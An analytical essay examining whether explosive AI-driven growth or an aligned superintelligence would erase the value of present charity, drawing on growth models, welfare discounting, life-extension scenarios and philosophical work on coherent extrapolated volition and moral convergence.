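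With less favourable values, the same method gives a much smaller rise. If a quarter of tasks resist automation and σ is one third, the rise is eightfold, or 11% a year over two decades. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such values pessimistic but accept that they could well prevent explosive growth.

In a 2019 paper that started much of this work, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as automation of this kind. They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that a few essential tasks that are hard to improve could prevent this. Davidson infers from their model that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and that keeping growth high requires a steady flow of newly automated tasks.

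### How fast the weak links go

Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure the effect from American data in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They set σ at 0.3 and begin with extreme cases. Software is about 2% of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 2%. If AI made cognitive work worth a third of the economy infinitely productive, output would rise by 18%. Both figures, like the tenfold limit in the example, assume that the supply of all other tasks stays fixed.

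The full simulation has two versions, both of which let workers move between tasks and let automation speed up research. In the first, machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of the American private business sector since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

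The slow version should reassure sceptics less than it seems to. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though this takes far longer than a century. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so economists could not use data from the coming decades to tell them apart.

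Jones and Tonetti's calibration depends on a measurement they call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They infer from this that machines in the private business sector improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The two simulations are best read as examples of what slow and fast automation would do.

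Comparisons between these results and GATE's need to account for σ, because GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6, which makes the bottlenecks milder. Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence for values between 0.45 and 0.87, but that evidence concerns substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti point out that this isn't the same as substitution between tasks when firms can choose which tasks to automate, so the evidence doesn't refute a figure of 0.3. Even a value of 0.3 doesn't necessarily imply slow growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, automating 90% of tasks at that value still raises output about 27-fold, which is growth of 18% a year if the increase takes twenty years, or under 7% if it takes fifty.

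The speed of automation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones's work, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, in part because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because they hold back all the others. So automating 1% of today's tasks every year would produce growth that is slow at first and extremely fast at the end.

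They also think regulation is unlikely to hold growth down for decades, because any country that allowed AI to spread would gain so much wealth and military power. During the industrial revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got around both bans. Davidson is less sure about obstacles in general. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck, such as slow physical experiments, the supply of materials or the time people need to adjust, would prevent 30% growth.

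### Much lower estimates for the next decade

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or less than 1% in total. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists similar figures from economists at the OECD (0.25 to 0.6 points) and the European Central Bank (0.29), alongside about 30 points for GATE.

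Much of this gap exists because Acemoglu estimates what AI will do to productivity by the mid-2030s, whereas Davidson asks what would happen if AI could do every job. Both could be right if such AI arrived in 2040. A low estimate for the next ten years is weak evidence against explosive growth later in the century, but direct evidence against the premise that it will come soon.

### What the reset claim needs from the models

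If a project's later benefits lose value, it is because the world is much richer when they arrive. How much richer depends on how long fast growth has lasted as well as on its rate, so the 30% threshold has no special importance for the reset claim. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
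| 3% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 17 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 | 237 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 14 | 190 | 2,620 |

Three years of 30% annual growth would count as explosive but would only slightly more than double the world's output. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, describe a slow automation in which output grows 10,000-fold over eighty years, within a single lifetime. That is about 12% a year, which would not count as explosive.

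Limits on land and energy might also stop fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that buildings and cities cover about 1.5% of the habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. At 30% a year, the economy would reach that limit in under eighteen years. Twenty years of such growth is possible only if people learn to get more from the same land and energy, and AI research might well make that possible.

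The growth also has to come while the project's benefits are still arriving. Suppose a bed net saves a child in 2026 who then lives for sixty years. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the economy is still growing at about 2.5% a year when the child is nearing fifty, so the growth version has hardly any effect on the value of the net. In the fast simulation, income explodes by the child's early thirties, and about half the child's life comes afterwards.

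A 190-fold rise in world output would not make everyone 190 times richer. GATE models a single typical household, so it can't predict how a family in rural Malawi would fare. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would sharply reduce workers' share of output, and that wages could rise or fall even as output exploded. A malaria survivor who depends on wages might therefore end up poorer, unless a government or someone else passed on part of the gains.

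Jones also warns that, because of weak links, the dangers of AI could arrive before the wealth. Growth has to wait until AI has automated almost every task, but someone who wants to do harm only needs to break one essential part of the system. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth but could still help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

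## Welfare calculations: what a present gain is worth in a much richer world

If explosive growth makes poor people rich, someone who calls today's gains negligible could mean that they are a tiny share of all the welfare there will ever be, that an extra dollar does little for a person who is already rich, or that the people helped would have become just as rich without the help. The gain itself disappears only in the last case.

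### A raise that lasts forty years

Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Under this assumption, a programme that raises someone's income from $1,000 to $1,100 a year for forty years adds ln(1.1), about 0.095, to their welfare in each year. A 10% raise would add the same amount whatever the person earned before.

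If the transition comes at the end of year ten and everyone has an income of exactly $50,000 from then on, the programme adds nothing after that date. Its benefit lasts ten years out of forty, so the retained share is 25%. If growth after the transition instead multiplies every income by fifty, the person gets $55,000 rather than $50,000. That is still a 10% raise and still adds 0.095 a year, so the retained share is 100%.

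A government could make incomes equal by replacing wages with the same payment to everyone. The programme's effect would grow with the economy if it had given the person, for example, a share in a business or a skill that stayed in demand. In an intermediate case, everyone keeps what they earn and receives another $49,000. The person then has $50,100 instead of $50,000, and the extra $100 adds only 0.002 a year.

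All this changes if welfare flattens out faster than a logarithm. The usual formula is

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

where c is income and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At η = 1 economists use the logarithm instead. If growth multiplies all incomes by m, the value of a given percentage raise changes by a factor of m^(1−η). With η = 2 and incomes fifty times higher, the 10% raise is worth a fiftieth of what it was.

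| From year 11 onwards | Income without and with the programme | Retained share, logarithm | Retained share, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $1,000 and $1,100 | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone has the same income | $50,000 and $50,000 | 25% | 25% |
| All incomes rise fiftyfold | $50,000 and $55,000 | 100% | 26.5% |
| Everyone gets an extra $49,000 | $50,000 and $50,100 | 27% | 25% |

So whether the programme still affects the person's income after the transition hardly matters if η = 2, but it matters a great deal if utility is logarithmic. In the logarithmic case, so does whether the effect is a percentage or a fixed sum.

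The 25% comes entirely from the first ten years, so a programme that pays off later would retain a smaller share. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has modelled the earnings gains from deworming schoolchildren as starting eight years after treatment and lasting forty years. If everyone had the same income after year ten, only two of those forty years would count, and the retained share would be 5%.

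### How quickly money loses its value

In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023), Kudymowa and Hu of Rethink Priorities point out that GiveWell has used two values of η. When it compared programmes, it treated every doubling of income as equally valuable, which implies η = 1. But when it compared a doubling now with a doubling later, it used η = 1.59, which gave the later doubling less value because the recipient would be richer by then.

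Kudymowa and Hu calculate how large that markdown should be. If incomes grow at a rate g, a percentage raise loses about (η − 1) × g of its value each year, and a fixed number of dollars loses about η × g. At 3% growth and η = 1.59, the rates are 1.8% and 4.8%. At 30% growth, the exact formula gives 17% and 52%. If η = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, the rate for a percentage raise is zero at any growth rate, so an evaluator would have no reason to mark down the raise because its recipients will be rich. A cash grant that yields a fixed sum would still lose value.

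The choice of η already affects which charities look best. In *We should value income doublings equally across time and place*, written for Founders Pledge, which researches where donors should give, Nico calculates that GiveWell's full discount rate implies an η of about 1.87. At that value, doubling an income in the United States is worth only 5% as much as doubling one in Kenya. If GiveWell used the logarithm everywhere, its rating of the deworming charity Unlimit Health would rise from 12.1 to 23.2. Nico doesn't know which value is right, but says that using two gives strange results. GiveWell's method values doubling a $2,500 income in Madagascar at 30% of doubling a $500 income there, but values the two equally if the richer person lives in Côte d'Ivoire.

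Specialists have not settled the question either. *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* (Ligon and Woolley, 2022) argues that the logarithm undervalues gifts to very poor people. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports on three expert reviews of the Rethink Priorities study, in which the treatment of η was one of the points in dispute.

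A high η shrinks the value of later riches as well as the programme's later benefits, so it doesn't simply favour the view that those riches make today's gains negligible. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), having $50,000 a year instead of $1,000 is worth 41 times as much as the 10% raise. With η = 2 it is worth only 10.8 times as much, and even an infinite income would be worth only 11 times as much. The less a person thinks extra money matters to the rich, the larger a small raise for a poor person looks beside a year of abundance.

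### Helping people while they are still poor

If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a gift of $100 adds about 48 times as much welfare at an income of $1,000 as at $50,000. Donors already rely on this when they choose between countries. *Allocating global aid to maximize utility* gives the basic argument, which is that money goes further for the average poorer person than for the average richer one. The same reasoning applies across time, so if people who are poor today will be rich in fifteen years, a donor who wants to relieve poverty should give before then.

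A donor could also invest the $100 and give the proceeds away after the transition. If the money grew fiftyfold, as incomes did, it would raise one person's new income of $50,000 by 10%. With logarithmic utility, that does exactly as much good as giving $100 at the start. With η = 2, it does a fiftieth as much good, and no gift to a single person on $50,000, however large, would match $100 given to someone on $1,000. The donor would have to give $100 each to about 2,300 people on $50,000, or about $230,000 in total, to do as much good.

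In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, argues for giving generously to global health now. ScienceMon reasons that if superintelligence soon goes horribly, there will be nobody left to help in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need help as badly as people do today.

Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead make nearly all human labour worthless while owners of capital grew rich, leaving billions of people without savings in need of help. A donor who had saved would have much more to give them, since investments would have done well. The calculation above assumes that recipients' incomes rise, so it does not apply to people whom growth leaves behind. Maresca also thought animals might still need help after a transition that went well for humans. Tristan Cook thought it more likely that money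 would be useless by then, in which case saving it would be a mistake.

In the same thread, Jackson Wagner clarified his earlier remark that a funder who expects AGI soon and puts everything into quick welfare gains, without trying to influence what is about to happen, "almost seems like parody". He said he meant the largest foundations, and he called ordinary donations to effective health charities admirable. His objection to such a funder is that AI work matters more than poverty relief.

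### Why a life saved can gain value

The income programme loses value in a richer world because an extra dollar adds less to the welfare of a richer person. The value of saving a life depends on how good the whole life is, and a year of life doesn't get worse as the person gets richer.

To put numbers on this, we have to choose the income at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for the person. Suppose, for illustration, that it is $250. With logarithmic utility, a year at $50,000 is then worth 3.8 times as much as a year at $1,000. With η = 2, it is worth 1.3 times as much, even though the same curve cuts the value of the later raise by 98%.

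Later wealth can't replace a bed net that saves a child's life. Growth may eventually make a poor child rich without earlier aid, but a child who dies of malaria in 2027 won't be alive to share in it. Without the net, the child would have lived to benefit from that growth only if something else had saved them.

Robert Hall and Charles Jones made a similar argument about health spending in a 2007 paper, which Coey (2026) applies to AGI. They asked whether a person who is getting richer would rather have a third car or another year of life. Because extra consumption loses value as people get richer and extra years of life don't, they argued that a richer society should spend a growing share of its income on health, as long as the money buys enough extra life. They suggested that the best share for the United States could pass 30% by the middle of the century. The actual share has since risen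 only from about 16% to 18%. Coey thinks AI might raise it further by making much longer lives possible, though expensive.

Kudymowa and Hu find the same idea in the literature on discounting. Many economists discount future health less than future income because they expect people to pay more for health as they grow richer. Others say there is neither good evidence nor a strong theoretical reason to expect this.

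### If the child lives for centuries

A good transition might also make lives longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that superintelligence could develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average.

Suppose a bed net saves a child who would ordinarily live another sixty years. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies at the end of year ten, a 10% chance that the child lives for 1,400 years, and an 80% chance of an ordinary life, the child can expect 189 more years. The retained share is 315%, so in this example the prospect of AI more than triples the value of the net, even after including the risk of extinction.

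However, 140 of the 189 years come from the one-in-ten chance of a very long life, and there are several ways to value those years. Bostrom allows that people may value extra years less when they already have many, and models this with a typical curve from health economics. When the curve is applied to plain years of life, 1,400 years are worth about ten times as much as sixty, rather than 23 times. Pure time preference makes a much bigger difference. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's medium rate, the 1,400 years are worth only 17% more than the sixty. At his lower rate of 1.5%, they are worth about 60% more. Anyone who rejects pure time preference, as Kudymowa and Hu recommend that GiveWell do, can't use it to discount the very long life.

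The biology is uncertain too. Coey notes that a drug that slows ageing in mice has, at best, lengthened their lives by about 10% so far. Just keeping a 70-year-old's risk of death from rising would increase their remaining life expectancy from 15 years to about 50, and nobody knows how to do that yet.

Cleo Nardo argues that donors who expect superintelligence should prefer saving lives to raising incomes, because people who survive until it arrives could live much longer. Nardo compares two ways of spending $5,000: saving a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria, or giving $1,000 to each of five families in Kenya. In the model, an ordinary life lasts 80 years, with one unit of welfare a year. If superintelligence arrives in fifty years, people alive then live to 1,000 and have 1,000 units a year. The cash goes to ten adults and raises each one's welfare by one unit a year, either for life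 or until superintelligence arrives.

Nardo measures how well a life goes by the logarithm of its total welfare. Without superintelligence, the benefit of saving the child is 2.77 and that of the cash is 6.93. If superintelligence is certain, the benefits are 12.15 and 0.00053, a ratio of about 23,000 to one. At a 50% chance of superintelligence, they are 7.46 and 3.47. By the same formula, saving the child becomes the better choice once the chance passes about 26%. Nardo says the inputs are "completely made up".

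Cash loses almost all its value in the model because of the logarithm, which builds in the assumption that a gain is negligible if it is a small share of lifetime welfare. Each adult gains 50 units of welfare before superintelligence arrives, out of a lifetime total of about 950,000. If we simply add up welfare instead, those 50 units compare with the 80 each adult would have gained without superintelligence, so the cash keeps 63% of its value. Saving the child is still far better, with a gain of about 950,000 units against 500 for all ten adults.

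Readers raised several objections. One is that a society after the transition might set aside a fixed amount of resources for human welfare, so one more person would leave slightly less for everybody else. Another is that superintelligence might make it easy to create any number of happy people, so the number of good future lives would hardly depend on which children survived until it arrived. This second objection works only if a new person fully replaces one who dies. Most people don't accept that, since they would think it terrible to let a thousand infants die even if their parents went on to have a thousand more.

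Bostrom's calculations include only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also includes the interests of everyone who might exist in future. Critics complained that his figures left out nearly every moral and practical difficulty. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more complicated account. The more weight a donor gives the person-affecting view, the more reason they have to value the centuries a child might live.

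The value of the extra years also depends on what they contain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make a life good after AGI. A person might have $50,000 a year for centuries but no useful work or political voice, and neither the income formula nor a count of years would include that loss.

### A small share of an enormous future

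The future could contain so many people that, on an impersonal view, anything done for those alive today seems to matter little by comparison. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* states that under longtermism, which gives great weight to how the far future goes, saving lives now has negligible value compared with making future lives more likely. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* accepts the related criticism that GiveWell's estimates ignore almost everything of value because they leave out long-term effects.

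A gain's share of the total is a poor guide to its importance. A child saved from malaria is one of about eight billion people alive, and nobody thinks the rescue is unimportant because the others exist. If astronomers found a trillion happy people on a distant planet, the child's share of all welfare would fall more than a hundredfold, but the child would lose nothing. A donor who had good reason to pay for the child's bed net before the discovery would have the same reason after it.

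The size of the future matters to the donor only if the same money could change it. The whole-future view then holds that the benefit to the future outweighs the present gain, which requires an estimate of how much a given sum would raise the chance of a good future. In the extinction models, the value of the same small cut in risk varied by a factor of about a hundred million. A tiny and poorly known change in the chance of an enormous future may be worth more than a bed net, but we can't conclude that from the size of the future alone.

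AI work might do more good per dollar than bed nets, even for a donor who counts only people alive now. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes a guess that $10 billion might cut existential risk by one percentage point, which would save lives twenty times more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. The next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more, which would reduce the advantage to less than twofold. On these figures, the case for reducing risk weakens as more money comes in, though a donor who counts the whole future might prefer it for much longer.

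Counting the whole future also makes the bed net's value harder to estimate. A child who survives may have children and grandchildren, work, vote, eat meat and influence other people. If nearly all value lies in long-term effects, the estimate should include the effects of all this too, and they could make the bed net worth far more or far less than the child's own sixty years.

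## Philosophical arguments: whether aligned AI would reach the same values from any start

Even if a superintelligence does exactly what its makers intended and can end almost any problem it works on, the benevolent version of the reset claim needs its fifth premise, that the superintelligence would produce the same world whatever laws, moral views and reform movements existed when it was built. How plausible that premise is depends on what the makers aligned the superintelligence with.

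### Four targets of alignment

Developers might build an AI that follows the orders of an operator, which could be a company, a government or a single person. The AI would pursue whatever that operator wanted. A campaign before the transition would still matter afterwards if it had changed the operator's values or helped decide who the operator was. If it had persuaded ten million people but not the operator, it might have no effect after the transition.

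Or they might build an AI that satisfies people's preferences at the time. It would need a rule for combining conflicting preferences, perhaps one that counts everyone equally or one that gives more weight to the rich. Under either rule, a society where a third of people object to some practice could get a different result from one where nobody does.

With both of these targets, the outcome depends on the start, because the AI does what its operator or the public wants. Some projects, such as fighting malaria, would still lose their later value, because nearly every operator and every public would like to be rid of the disease. But this relies on people already agreeing about malaria, so it gives no reason to expect the same for causes on which they disagree.

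More ambitious makers might align AI with people's idealised values, the values they would hold with better information and longer reflection. Or they might aim at moral truth, meaning whatever is right even if nobody believes it yet. In either case, a society's starting values might not matter. If a slaveholder and an abolitionist would have the same idealised values, an AI that acted on those values would do the same thing in a society run by either of them.

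For this to happen with idealised values, four things have to be true:

1. The reflection takes place before anyone makes irreversible choices.
2. It leads everyone to one end point.
3. The end point does not depend on how people set up the reflection.
4. Those in power accept the result.

If the target is moral truth, the second and third conditions become that there is a moral truth and that AIs from makers with different moral views can all find it. Someone who gives each of the four conditions an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

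The first condition could fail simply because AI moves fast. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that an AI-driven industrial expansion might let people settle other star systems within years or decades. The first wave of settlement would take essentially all the resources humanity will ever have. If governments divided those resources by a hastily agreed rule, people might later realize the rule was wrong but be unable to change it.

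### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the best-known proposal for aligning AI with idealised values. Under this proposal, known as CEV, an AI would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because the diamond is there and he would have asked for that box if he had known. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the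 killing out of Fred's volition.

An AI using CEV would do this for everybody and look for wishes that agree. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Later in the same paper he reduces these rules to suggestions, because he wants the process to be free to replace itself with something better. He had changed his mind on this within two days of writing the first version.

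Yudkowsky suggests that people's wishes might agree because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or careless thinking, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, for example, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well.

He was far from sure that this would be enough. He wrote that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely instead of forcing an answer. He also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice when the AI extrapolates their wishes. The other 80% would protect themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the majority. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to block it in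 advance, because programmers who chose the outcome would be taking over the world.

CEV therefore gives the reset claim less support than its name suggests. If the outcome depends on whether 20% or 60% of people would grow kinder on reflection, a campaign that changes how people think about cruelty could decide it. When the extrapolation gives no predictable answer, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open until people decide for themselves, and advocates could still influence what they decide. The process also starts from the humans alive at the time. They would decide whether to give chimpanzees a say, and animals would count only as far as people, after reflection, wanted them to.

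The third condition isn't guaranteed either. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points or all to the same one. He didn't mind which, as long as the result was a nice place to live. That may be a sensible attitude for a programmer, but outcomes that are all nice to live in could still differ greatly in how they treat those a present campaign is trying to help.

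### Why reflection might bring people together

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, moral disagreement might be like disagreement about an unproved theorem. Two mathematicians can start with opposite hunches and still both accept a proof once they see it.

If ethics works like this, humans may not have got far with it. Nick Bostrom, who discusses CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014), speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it. He compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where they consider whether superintelligent advice would bring people to agree. They accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. For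 example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI could settle many such disputes and point out errors of reasoning that people would recognise once shown them.

Optimists can also point to the past. Most societies have given up slavery, and as countries grow richer their people tend to become more secular and care more about self-expression. Forethought gives three explanations that offer little comfort about the future:

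- History may have produced one large wave of liberal values that could easily have been a different wave, for instance if China had industrialised first.
- Liberal values may suit industrial economies, which would stop being a reason to hold them once human labour had no economic value.
- Trade and the fear of war may push societies to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that ended its support for polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

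We also judge past values by our own, so we would expect history to look like progress. Even if the progress is real, it has often depended on oppressed groups protesting and organising. Future people might design digital minds that never complain, so those with the most reason to object would not do so.

People's present agreement may also be a poor guide to whether their values would converge, because they have reflected so little. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set off from the same spot. Whichever way they go, they are still close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Today, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support better health care. With the technology to redesign minds, the first might fill the future with beings in simple bliss who hardly want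 anything, which the second would consider a waste.

The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, while people who disagree about ethics often disagree about what counts as a good reason. A realist can answer that there are facts about good reasons too, and that a superintelligence would be better at finding them. This may be true, and it would make convergence much more likely than if there were no such facts, but people might still not act on what they learn.

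### Knowing what is right and doing it

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it doesn't, everyone might come to hold the same true moral beliefs without changing how they act. If it does, people who like their present lives have a reason to avoid learning what is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the moral truth, if there is one, would probably strike most people as strange or even alien, which makes both problems worse.

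They suspect that most people today would either see no point in open-ended moral reflection or regard their idealised selves as undesirable strangers. An argument that would persuade somebody after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same, and limit the reflection so that it could never reach a conclusion they disliked.

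Wealth might make people more generous, because most of us want only so much for ourselves, but billionaires' giving is only weak evidence for this. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. An immensely rich person might also want endless things that help nobody, such as more galaxies than a rival. Forethought also considers a slower process, in which patient altruists save more than other people and eventually own most of the wealth, but the important decisions might be made before then.

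Some readers of drafts of Forethought's essay were more optimistic. They thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, because under the right conditions the dictator would discover what was valuable and come to want it. Anyone who uses convergence to support the reset claim has to believe something similar, because if every starting point leads to the same values, it doesn't matter whether the reflection begins with a parliament or a dictator.

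### A consistent villain

A ruler might want above all to make his enemies' descendants suffer. Suppose he has no false beliefs about them, no conflicting desires and no wish to become a better person. More knowledge would only help him find them, and faster thinking would help him hurt them. Reflection can remove errors and contradictions, but his aim doesn't depend on any. A realist can say that he is wrong about what is valuable, but someone who thinks values come only from a person's own attitudes has to accept that the ruler might reflect forever and not change.

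Defenders of convergence can reply that few real people are like this, because cruel people usually believe false things about their victims or have some wish to be decent that reflection could strengthen. That seems right to me about most people. But the reset claim must also hold for whoever has power during the transition, and Yudkowsky's example of a selfish majority shows that indifference would be enough to produce terrible results.

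Kind people could also reach different values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. They would still have to agree on which physical systems have experiences and which experiences are best, out of an enormous range that includes many no human has had. If no facts about value settle these questions, shared human preferences seem much too vague to lead both people to the same answer. People who accept other moral views would have even more to agree on, such as how to weigh one good against another.

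### Which idealised self?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what you should value is determined by what an idealised version of you would value. He had treated this view as roughly his best guess about ethics, and many people he knew took it for granted. He finds three problems with it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

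The view risks being circular because you need values to decide which version of yourself is ideal. One person might want their idealised self to be more compassionate, while another might want theirs to be more loyal to their faith. Yudkowsky had already noticed a form of this problem. He thought you could not define wisdom by asking what a wiser you would say it was, but you could ask what you would say if you knew more, and then let that better-informed self take the next step.

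Indeterminacy arises because there are many ways to improve a person's knowledge and thinking, and they may lead to different values. If you read the great defenders of liberty this year and those of equality next year, you might end up with different convictions than if you had read them in the opposite order, and neither order is obviously the right one. If two idealised versions of you disagree, the facts about you may not determine which one to follow.

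Carlsmith uses "passivity" to mean treating your values as something that a hypothetical process has already fixed and that you only have to discover. He thinks you must at some point actively decide what kind of person to be. You can still be wrong about how to get what you already value, and you can choose to trust an idealised self, but no such self has automatic authority over you. He illustrates this with a hugely enhanced version of himself whose favourite world he can't understand, and says that a world of happy puppies seems a safer choice.

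Some of his readers defended a more cautious kind of idealisation. You could begin with a self you clearly have reason to trust more, such as one who is less tired and has more time, and let that self choose the next small improvement. This does much to answer the worry about circularity but less to answer the one about indeterminacy, because an early step can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and in a group it can change who influences all the later steps. Another suggestion was to use idealised values as a stopgap until somebody works out what morality really is. That may be wise, but we couldn't then be confident that reflection would lead everyone to the same values.

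Carlsmith allows that the idea would hold under some strong empirical assumptions. If nearly all reasonable ways of reflecting gave the same answer, it would hardly matter which one people chose. Researchers can test small versions of this claim with experiments and simulations, but philosophical argument alone does not seem to establish it.

### How close is close enough?

Even a small remaining disagreement could matter a lot if only a narrow range of futures is very good. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of the outcomes they think could happen, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half that value. They compare values using gambles. If you should choose a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction over the certainty of some other future, that other future has less than half the value of the best one.

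They ask whether what they call common-sense utopia would qualify. In this future, a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with hardly any war, environmental damage or animal suffering. It might still have a single serious flaw that most of its inhabitants never notice. For example, it might be tiny compared with what humanity could have built across the galaxy, its inhabitants might own digital beings and give them much worse lives than those beings could have had, or they might have banned the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

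Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, so that one low score makes the total low. For example, a future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.82, but a product of only 0.1. MacAskill has nevertheless become more hopeful, raising his estimate of the expected value of a future in which humanity survives from less than 1% of what it could be to 5–10%.

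The reset claim does not need such exact agreement for every project. Forethought imagines two moral views that each rank improvements by priority. Both might begin with easily cured diseases and then extreme poverty, and differ only much further down the list. For a malaria charity, it is enough that reflection leads people to any of the many values that favour curing malaria. For a campaign about the moral standing of animals or digital minds, reflection has to bring people to agree on the question that divides them now. So the benevolent version is more plausible for health than for moral advocacy, mostly for reasons unrelated to convergence.

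One reader asked why anyone should aim at such a narrow target, if they will probably miss it, instead of improving the futures that are easier to reach. In a comment on *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, an author calls the work exploratory and says it is still unclear how much anyone can do about these questions.

### Trade between people who still disagree

People whose values never converge might still each get most of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a more likely route to a very good future than widespread agreement. They imagine one group that wants a common-sense utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would think the result close to ideal, even if one was far smaller than the other. AI could help by finding such bargains and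 enforcing them.

Trade works best when groups care about different things. Two groups that both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a disagreement between people who think a great future must remain recognisably human and people who want successors with values radically different from ours. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should follow, which trade may or may not resolve.

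If trade goes well, advocacy before the transition could matter a great deal even if it persuades few people. Suppose everyone has equal wealth, 1% of people care about the welfare of digital workers, and giving those workers good lives would take 0.5% of all resources. The 1% could pay for this with half of their wealth, whereas nobody would pay if nobody cared. A campaign that raised support from 1% to half the population would not make the workers any better off.

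That pattern does not hold for goals that can always absorb more resources. If someone values every extra galaxy of happy people as much as the last, what they achieve depends on how much they control, so doubling the number of people with this goal might double what they achieve. They would also have to bargain with others whose goals were just as unlimited.

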